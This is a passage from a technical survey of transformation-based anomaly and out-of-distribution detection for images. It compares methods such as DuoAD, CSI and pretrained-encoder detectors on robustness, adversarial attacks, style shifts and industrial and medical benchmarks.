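In graphs, the training data often already contains unlabelled anomalies. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen, who criticised the use of labelled anomalies for tuning, propose AutoGAD, which chooses the settings by internal evaluation. Internal measures are calculated from the data and the detector's output, without labels. Any such measure can be misleading, because a detector can clearly separate a few accounts in a payment network from the rest and still pick the wrong ones, such as unusually large businesses when the aim is to find fraud.

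#### DuoAD's test for harmless alterations

*DuoAD* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled images to choose transformations for industrial inspection. Its detector needs as little as one photograph of a normal part and no training. It uses a pretrained network to compute features of small patches of that photograph, stores them, and flags a new part if the features of its patches are far from all the stored ones.

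Adding rotated copies of the reference photograph helps if parts arrive at any angle. But if a component must always sit upright, a rotated copy would teach the detector to accept one that is mounted sideways. DuoAD uses alterations as invariance augmentations, so they should leave a normal part looking normal, whereas CSI's OOD-ness test selects alterations that make an image look out-of-distribution.

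To decide, DuoAD takes a set $X$ of unlabelled images and computes a summary vector for each with the pretrained network. The coherence $S(X)$ is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of different images. DuoAD then alters the images with a candidate $\phi$ and accepts the candidate if

$$S(\phi(X)) \geq \frac{S(X)}{1+\tau_\phi}$$

where $\tau_\phi$ is a tolerance. If the original coherence is 0.90 and the tolerance 0.05, for example, the altered images need a coherence of at least 0.857. A rotation that lowers it to 0.88 passes, and one that lowers it to 0.80 fails.

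Tang and colleagues argue that defects in the unlabelled images do little harm, because the summary vector mostly reflects the whole object rather than a small scratch. A scratch also appears both before and after the alteration, so its effect largely cancels. This should work for small defects but less well when many parts are badly deformed.

The rule for choosing alterations contributed little to DuoAD's high detection AUROCs. With one reference photograph and the newer of two pretrained networks, adding the rule changed the AUROC from 97.5% to 97.7% on the MVTec-AD benchmark and from 93.3% to 93.2% on VisA. Both changes are smaller than the variation between random seeds. The rule helped a little more with locating defects on MVTec-AD, where the pixel-level score rose from 94.1% to 94.7%.

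The rule also requires someone to set a separate tolerance for each kind of alteration, although Tang and colleagues use the same configuration for all their data sets.

The table shows which data each method uses to choose its transformations. The second column also identifies methods whose developers used anomalies to tune other settings.

| Method | Data used | Criterion | Data type |
|---|---|---|---|
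| GOAD | None for drawing the matrices | Random choice | Tables; on images, hand-picked transformations |
| SORTAD | Training data; anomalies for tuning other settings | Transformed rows lie close together and far from those of earlier transformations | Tables |
| NeuTraL AD | Training data; part of the test set for the form of the transformations on time series | Views resemble the original more than each other | Time series and tables |
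| NeuCoReClass AD | Training data | Low combined loss for contrast, reconstruction and naming | Time series |
| ProtoX-AD | Training data, with expert knowledge if the transformations are hand-made | Hand-picked, or learned with the detector | Time series |
| ST-SSAD | Training data and unlabelled test data | Altered training images align with the test data | Images |
| AutoGAD | Unlabelled graph that may contain anomalies | Internal evaluation without labels | Graphs |
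| DuoAD | Unlabelled images that may contain defects | Altered images remain similar to each other | Industrial images |

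## How these detectors fare under harder tests and against later methods

Choosing the transformations from in-domain data meets only some of the demands on a working detector. Mohseni and colleagues list four:

- **No OOD training data**: the detector uses no outliers for training or tuning.
- **No outlier-dependent settings**: its settings don't have to change with the kind of outlier.
- **Generality**: it detects outliers both near to and far from the training data.
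- **Robustness**: it still works when the images are blurred, noisy or otherwise disturbed.

Their conference poster rates eight detectors on the first two criteria and gives AUROCs, in percent, for the third. All eight were trained on CIFAR-10, so the far-OOD images are again house numbers and the near-OOD images are from CIFAR-100.

| Method | Uses outliers | Outlier-dependent settings | Mixture of six OOD sets | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
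|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Yes | High | 88.1 | 96.7 | 85.8 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | High | 92.2 | 99.1 | 88.5 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | Low | 96.9 | 98.8 | 93.4 |
| Rotation-based detector | No | Low | 94.3 | 98.0 | 91.9 |
| CSI, ensembled | No | Low | 94.1 | 97.4 | 90.6 |
| Gram matrices | No | None | 95.1 | 99.5 | 79.0 |
| SSD | No | None | 92.7 | 93.8 | 90.4 |
| Mohseni and colleagues | No | None | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.1 |

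Their own method performs most evenly, with a gap of 2.5 points between far and near out-of-distribution images, compared with 20.5 for Gram matrices. The gap is small partly because the method does worse than most of the others on house numbers. Their simpler network, which only recognises the transformations, has a wider gap, but many users would prefer it because it does better on house numbers.

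The near-OOD figure for CSI is also doubtful. The criteria table gives 90.6%, but the main results on the same poster by Mohseni and colleagues give 92.1% for the same pair of image sets. The table may contain the wrong version of CSI, since 90.6% is close to what Tack and colleagues reported without averaging over rotations. The lead over CSI is 3.5 points if the 90.6% figure is right and 2.0 points if the 92.1% figure is.

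### Corrupted images

Mohseni and colleagues tested robustness by applying 15 corruptions at five strengths each. The Gram-matrix detector lost 4.23 AUROC points on average and the Mahalanobis detector lost 5.24, while outlier exposure and the rotation-based detector each lost more than 14.

These losses are large enough to reverse the ranking. Subtracting them from each method's average over the six OOD sets lowers outlier exposure from 96.2% to about 82% at best and the rotation-based detector from 94.1% to about 80%, while the other two stay near 90%. The detector that did worst on near-OOD images is therefore one of the two that handle corruption best, and it might be a reasonable choice for a camera with a dirty lens.

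A likely reason for the rotation-based detector's loss is that it can't distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar one in a degraded image. If heavy noise hides a dog's head and legs, the detector misclassifies the rotation, and the dog looks like an outlier. A classifier that recognises blurring has a more direct problem, because a photograph that is already blurred looks like the altered version.

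### Running time

Transformation-based scores also take longer to compute. In the timing test by Mohseni and colleagues:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Multiple of the ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 9.3 | 1 |
| Rotation-based detector | 39.1 | 4.2 |
| Mohseni and colleagues | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| CSI, ensembled | 163.2 | 17.5 |

The factor of about four for the rotation-based detector is what one would expect from running the network on four rotations.

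According to the poster, the method needs no more computation or memory than an ensemble of networks. This is plausible for memory, since the heads share one encoder, but for running time it depends on the ensemble. Five ordinary classifiers would take about five times as long as one, which is less than the 8.2 times measured here for this method.

### A sturdier classifier

Robustness can also mean that the classifier keeps giving the right label when an image changes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether rotation prediction helps with this.

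One of their tests used *adversarial attacks*, in which someone changes an image slightly in order to fool the network. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ that maximises the classification loss:

$$\max_{x'} \; -\log p(y \mid x') \quad \text{such that no colour value changes by more than } \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a person would hardly notice the change. The attack takes 20 or 100 small steps, each of which moves every colour value in the direction that raises the loss. The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which attacks the training images too and teaches the network to label them correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues added a rotation head to it, with these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

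| Training | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 84.2 | 44.8 |
| Adversarial, with rotation prediction | 83.5 | 50.4 |

The benefit of rotation prediction grew with the strength of the attack. However, adding it to TRADES, a stronger defence, raised accuracy under attack by only 1.22 points. Every network with a rotation head in this comparison also had adversarial training, so the results don't show that rotation prediction protects a classifier by itself.

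Rotation training by itself did help against ordinary corruption. It raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 72.3% to 76.9%, with gains of more than 11 points for Gaussian noise and for distortion like that seen through uneven glass. The rotation-trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one only on JPEG compression. The two networks were about equally accurate on clean images (95.5% with rotation training and 94.7% without), so the usual accuracy test would have missed most of the benefit.

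Rotation training also made the classifier less sensitive to wrong training labels. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones and averaged the error over all the levels. On CIFAR-10, rotation training reduced this average from 27.4% to 21.8%. This makes sense because the program rotates the images itself, so the rotation labels stay correct however bad the class labels are.

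The corruption results are compatible with the detection results, where the rotation-based detector lost more than 14 points, because the two tests measure different things. The network may still classify a noisy truck correctly when its confidence has dropped to the level it has for an outlier. The detector then raises a false alarm.

### Attacks on the detector

An attacker may want to fool the detector instead of the classifier, for example by making an outlier look in-distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this, since their test-time attack deliberately did not target the rotation head.

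A rotation score may seem harder to attack, because one altered image has to fool the network in four orientations. But the attacker can simply look for a small change $\delta$ that lowers the total loss:

$$\min_{\delta} \; -\sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x+\delta))$$

Rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees only rearranges the pixels, so the attacker can compute how each pixel affects all four losses and use the same step-by-step method as before. Having to manipulate four predictions probably makes the attack harder, but the attacker can know which rotations the detector uses.

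Azizmalayeri, Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, addressed the general problem of making out-of-distribution detectors resist attack. Their own detector takes its features from a pretrained network that already resists attacks, and trains against outliers generated by a second network. They report that, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the training data, it clearly outperforms earlier methods on attacked images and keeps a high AUROC on ordinary ones. Like adversarial training for classifiers, this method deliberately makes the network resistant. None of the criteria for choosing transformations in the earlier sections selects for resistance to attack, so there is little reason to expect the chosen transformations to provide it.

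### Aeroplanes turned on their side

Many changes to an image are neither hostile nor damaging. A screw on a conveyor belt is the same screw at any angle, so a factory would want the detector to accept it. Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether detectors do. They took detectors for CIFAR-10 airplanes, with the other nine classes as outliers, and added airplanes rotated by 90 degrees to the familiar test images. These are the AUROCs in percent:

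| Method | Approach | Usual test | With rotated airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN2 | Nearest training image in a pretrained network's features | 83.1 | 66.3 |
| CSI | Contrastive learning with rotation as a shift | 89.8 | 52.1 |
| PANDA | Pretrained features adapted to the training images | 87.5 | 76.0 |
| FITYMI | Artificially generated near-outliers | 99.2 | 94.6 |

CSI's AUROC fell by far the most, from 89.8% to 52.1%. Its AUROC on the rotated airplanes alone was probably even lower. If the test had equal numbers of rotated and upright airplanes, the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, so the rotated group's was 2 × 52.1 − 89.8, or about 14%. CSI would then usually have given a rotated airplane a higher anomaly score than a frog or a truck.

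CSI's training should produce this behaviour, because it pushes rotated copies away from upright ones. Khazaie and colleagues treat it as a failure, which it would be for the screw, but it would catch a real fault in a component that must sit upright. As with the truck in fog, the result depends on what is counted as an outlier in the test. Rotated copies are normal in this test, whereas CSI is trained to treat them as outliers.

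Mukhoti and colleagues keep the two requirements separate by putting "shifted" samples in a different category from near-OOD ones. A detector trained with shifting transformations may do well on near-OOD images because it is sensitive to changes that another user wants it to ignore. If all the training images are upright, for example, in-domain data can't determine whether the detector should flag rotated images or ignore the rotation.

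Khazaie and colleagues argue that adding harmless alterations to the training data won't solve the problem either, because no list of them can be complete. This objection is fair where nobody knows which harmless changes will occur, but it seems too pessimistic where they are known in advance. For example, a factory whose parts arrive at any angle can train on rotated copies.

### CIFAR-100 beside a common benchmark

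Almost all the comparisons so far come from researchers proposing their own detectors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets up a common benchmark to make results from different papers comparable. It includes the full ImageNet collection and large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2.

The benchmark offers a rough check on the CIFAR-100 results of Mohseni and colleagues, which were their most surprising. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists several simple scores in *OOD Detection on OpenOOD CIFAR-100 (Near-OOD)* (2026) and *OOD Detection on OpenOOD CIFAR-100 Far-OOD* (2026). Neither list has an entry for rotation prediction or CSI. The figures are AUROCs in percent:

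| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (combines all the logits) | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| ODIN | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.7 | 69.4 |

With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set, the ordinary classifier of Mohseni and colleagues scored 78.3%, close to the simple scores in the table, so it doesn't seem to be an unusually weak baseline. Their network trained only to name the transformations scored a similar 79.3%. The full method scored 91.6%, more than ten points above the highest figure in the near-OOD list. The comparison is loose because the benchmark uses its own outlier sets, but a lead this large strengthens the case for a replication.

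Rotation looks like a poor choice here too. The rotation-based detector scored 74.7% in the tests of Mohseni and colleagues, below four of the five simple scores. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar problem in classification, where rotation training raised the error on CIFAR-100 by 2.3 points when all the labels were correct. They attribute this to a training length chosen on CIFAR-10 and say that longer fine-tuning removes the increase. If they are right, part of the detection loss on CIFAR-100 could also come from settings carried over from CIFAR-10.

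### Starting from a pretrained encoder

The detectors in the earlier sections mostly learn their features from scratch, using only in-domain images. The main alternative uses an encoder pretrained on a large, general image collection. The simplest version needs no further training. It computes features for the in-domain images, then scores a new image by the distance from its features to the nearest in-domain features.

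Khazaie and colleagues tested this in the one-class setting with four encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Two are ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, larger versions of the ResNet-18 used in earlier experiments, and the other two are Vision Transformers (ViT). The last two columns add altered images of the normal class, which the detector should accept. "Alterations" are rotations, mirroring, crops and colour changes, and "corruptions" are 19 kinds of disturbance such as noise, blur and fog. The bottom row gives CSI's originally published results for comparison.

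| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 groups | CIFAR-10 with alterations | CIFAR-10 with corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 90.9 | 89.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 92.5 |
| CSI, from scratch | 94.3 | 89.6 | – | – |

The largest encoder beats CSI by about five points on CIFAR-10 and nine on the groups of CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it rates the outlier as more familiar than the normal image in 0.6% of pairs, compared with 5.7% for CSI. Its score on cats, a difficult class for transformation-based detectors, is 98.0% even before the adjustment described next.

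The table uses features that Khazaie and colleagues scaled to length 1:

$$v' = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This step matters a great deal for some encoders. Without it, ResNet-50 scored 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-152 scored 89.5%, both below CSI, while ViT-L/16 hardly changed. Vector length was useful for detection in CSI because CSI's training made length reflect which images were familiar. There is no such reason to expect an encoder pretrained on other images to produce longer vectors for the normal class.

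On CIFAR-10, the two ResNets needed the scaling to beat CSI, while both Vision Transformers beat it without scaling, ViT-B/16 by less than a point and ViT-L/16 by five points. The comparison is uneven because CSI used a ResNet-18 and only the images of one class. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants the best detector, but it does matter for deciding whether transformation learning is a worse idea or simply had less data and a smaller network.

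### Has the encoder already seen the outliers?

On ImageNet-30, all four encoders scored at least 99.9% with scaled features, while the best one-class detector of Hendrycks and colleagues, trained from scratch, averaged 85.7%. But the encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes all thirty classes, so they had already learned to tell every normal class in this test from every outlier class. The result shows that these features can distinguish known categories, but it is weak evidence about how well they detect objects that are new to the encoder.

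CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same problem. Its photographs come from a different collection than ImageNet's, but ImageNet also contains many breeds of dog and kinds of ship and truck.

Under a strict reading of the first criterion, a pretrained detector has used outliers. Mohseni and colleagues mark outlier exposure down for training on a stand-in collection, and pretraining data may include images that resemble the test outliers much more closely. Outlier exposure does differ in that it teaches the network to flag the extra images, while pretraining only teaches it to represent them. Still, a fair comparison with a detector trained from scratch has to mention the extra data.

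Whether the overlap is a problem in practice depends on the outliers. In a photo app, most will be everyday objects, and an encoder pretrained on nearly all of them has an advantage worth keeping, even if it makes the experiment less clean. A hospital's outliers may look like nothing in the pretraining data, so a score of 99% on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the detector will catch them.

Medical images therefore make a better test. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues compared CSI with later detectors on twelve kinds of data in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts* (2025). Five of those detectors (MSAD, UniAD, RD4AD, ReContrast and Transformaly) use networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows their average AUROC beside CSI's, in percent, on some of the data. "Shifted" means the test images differ in style from the training images, for instance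 because another hospital took them.

| Data | CSI, usual | Pretrained, usual | CSI, shifted | Pretrained, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 68.9 | 85.6 | 55.6 | 66.3 |
| Industrial defects (MVTec-AD) | 63.8 | 90.7 | 51.2 | 56.9 |
| Brain scans | 86.4 | 94.6 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| Retinal photographs | 83.9 | 92.8 | 55.3 | 60.7 |
| Lymph-node slides | 60.2 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 60.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 89.8 | 73.9 | 72.3 | 55.3 |
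| Clothing | 87.4 | 81.3 | 74.5 | 58.7 |
| All twelve | 72.6 | 79.5 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

In the usual test, the pretrained detectors lead by eight or nine points on brain scans and retinal photographs, even though they were pretrained on ImageNet's images of everyday objects. Earlier exposure to the outliers can't easily explain that lead, so pretraining must provide features useful well beyond ImageNet's categories. On lymph-node slides, the lead shrinks to three points, and two of the five detectors do slightly worse than CSI.

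CSI may also have been at a disadvantage on some of these images. Tissue on a slide has no right way up, so rotation is a bad shifting transformation for it, as it was for textures. Using the OOD-ness test to choose the transformation for each data set would make the comparison fairer to the older approach.

### What happens when the style changes

Style changes remove most of the pretrained detectors' advantage. Across all twelve kinds of data, their average lead over CSI falls from seven points to under three, and both approaches end up not far above chance. On brain scans, CSI does better than the pretrained detectors. The usual scans include the skull and the shifted ones don't, so a detector that has learned to associate the skull with healthy scans will flag every shifted image as abnormal. RD4AD, one of the five pretrained detectors, falls from 98.6% to 43.7%, which is below chance.

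The detector that Mirzaei and colleagues propose combines a pretrained encoder with artificial outliers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find the part of a normal image that most influences a pretrained network, using a method called Grad-CAM.
2. Distort a region there, covering 20% to 50% of the image, and treat the result as an outlier.
3. Apply mild changes, such as different colours, to both the normal images and the artificial outliers.
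4. Train a new network, the student, to match the pretrained one, the teacher, on normal images and to differ from it on the artificial outliers.

At test time, a large mismatch between teacher and student marks an outlier. The distortion acts as a shifting transformation confined to the object, and the mild changes act as invariance augmentations. Because the distortion leaves the background unchanged, the student can't use the background to recognise an artificial outlier.

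This detector averaged 88.3% in the usual test and 76.6% after the style shift. Tests on five of the data sets suggest that it matters which part of the image is distorted. On shifted images, distorting the region Grad-CAM picked averaged 79.7%, compared with 73.0% for a random region. A version with no artificial outliers and a simpler loss reached 59.8%.

The design of the tests may explain part of the advantage. Mirzaei and colleagues created the style shift themselves for the two industrial data sets, using light augmentations of the background for hazelnuts in MVTec-AD, and their detector also trains on light augmentations. But after the shift it also leads on six of the seven real-world pairs of data sets. The exception is skin disease, where it scores 70.8% and UniAD scores 72.5%. Its shifted AUROC averages 74.8% over all seven, compared with 63.9% for GLAD, the next best. So artificial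 outliers still seem useful in 2025, as one component of a detector whose features come partly from pretraining.

### Where learning from scratch still competes

CSI no longer competes with later methods on industrial inspection. Trained on the normal images, it scores 63.8% on MVTec-AD and 65.2% on VisA. DuoAD, which chooses its augmentations from unlabelled images, reaches 97.7% and 93.2% with a single reference photograph and no training. Tang and colleagues also report 84.5% on Real-IAD, a newer benchmark with more than 150,000 images, so the problem isn't solved. The figures for CSI and DuoAD come from different experiments, but gaps of 34 and 28 points are too large for that alone to explain. Some of the gap probably comes from CSI's use of rotation, which is poorly suited to detecting small scratches.

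The kind of pretraining also matters. DuoAD's best results use DINOv3, which learned from images without captions. WinCLIP uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and scores 93.1% on MVTec-AD and 83.8% on VisA with one photograph. Tang and colleagues suggest that matching text favours the overall meaning of an image over fine detail. This is plausible because captions rarely mention details such as hairline cracks, but the two detectors differ in other ways too.

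Digits and clothing are the clearest exceptions to the pattern. In the tests of Mirzaei and colleagues, CSI beat all five pretrained detectors on handwritten digits, before and after the style shift. On clothing, MSAD scored higher than CSI in the usual test (90.8% against 87.4%) but dropped to 55.0% on shifted images, where CSI scored 74.5%. Digits and clothing are simple shapes, mostly with a fixed orientation and unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so recognising rotations is a sensible task and pretraining helps less. The teacher-student detector still beat CSI on both, by 3.3 points on digits and 4.7 on clothing in the usual test, and by 1.5 and 4.2 after the shift.
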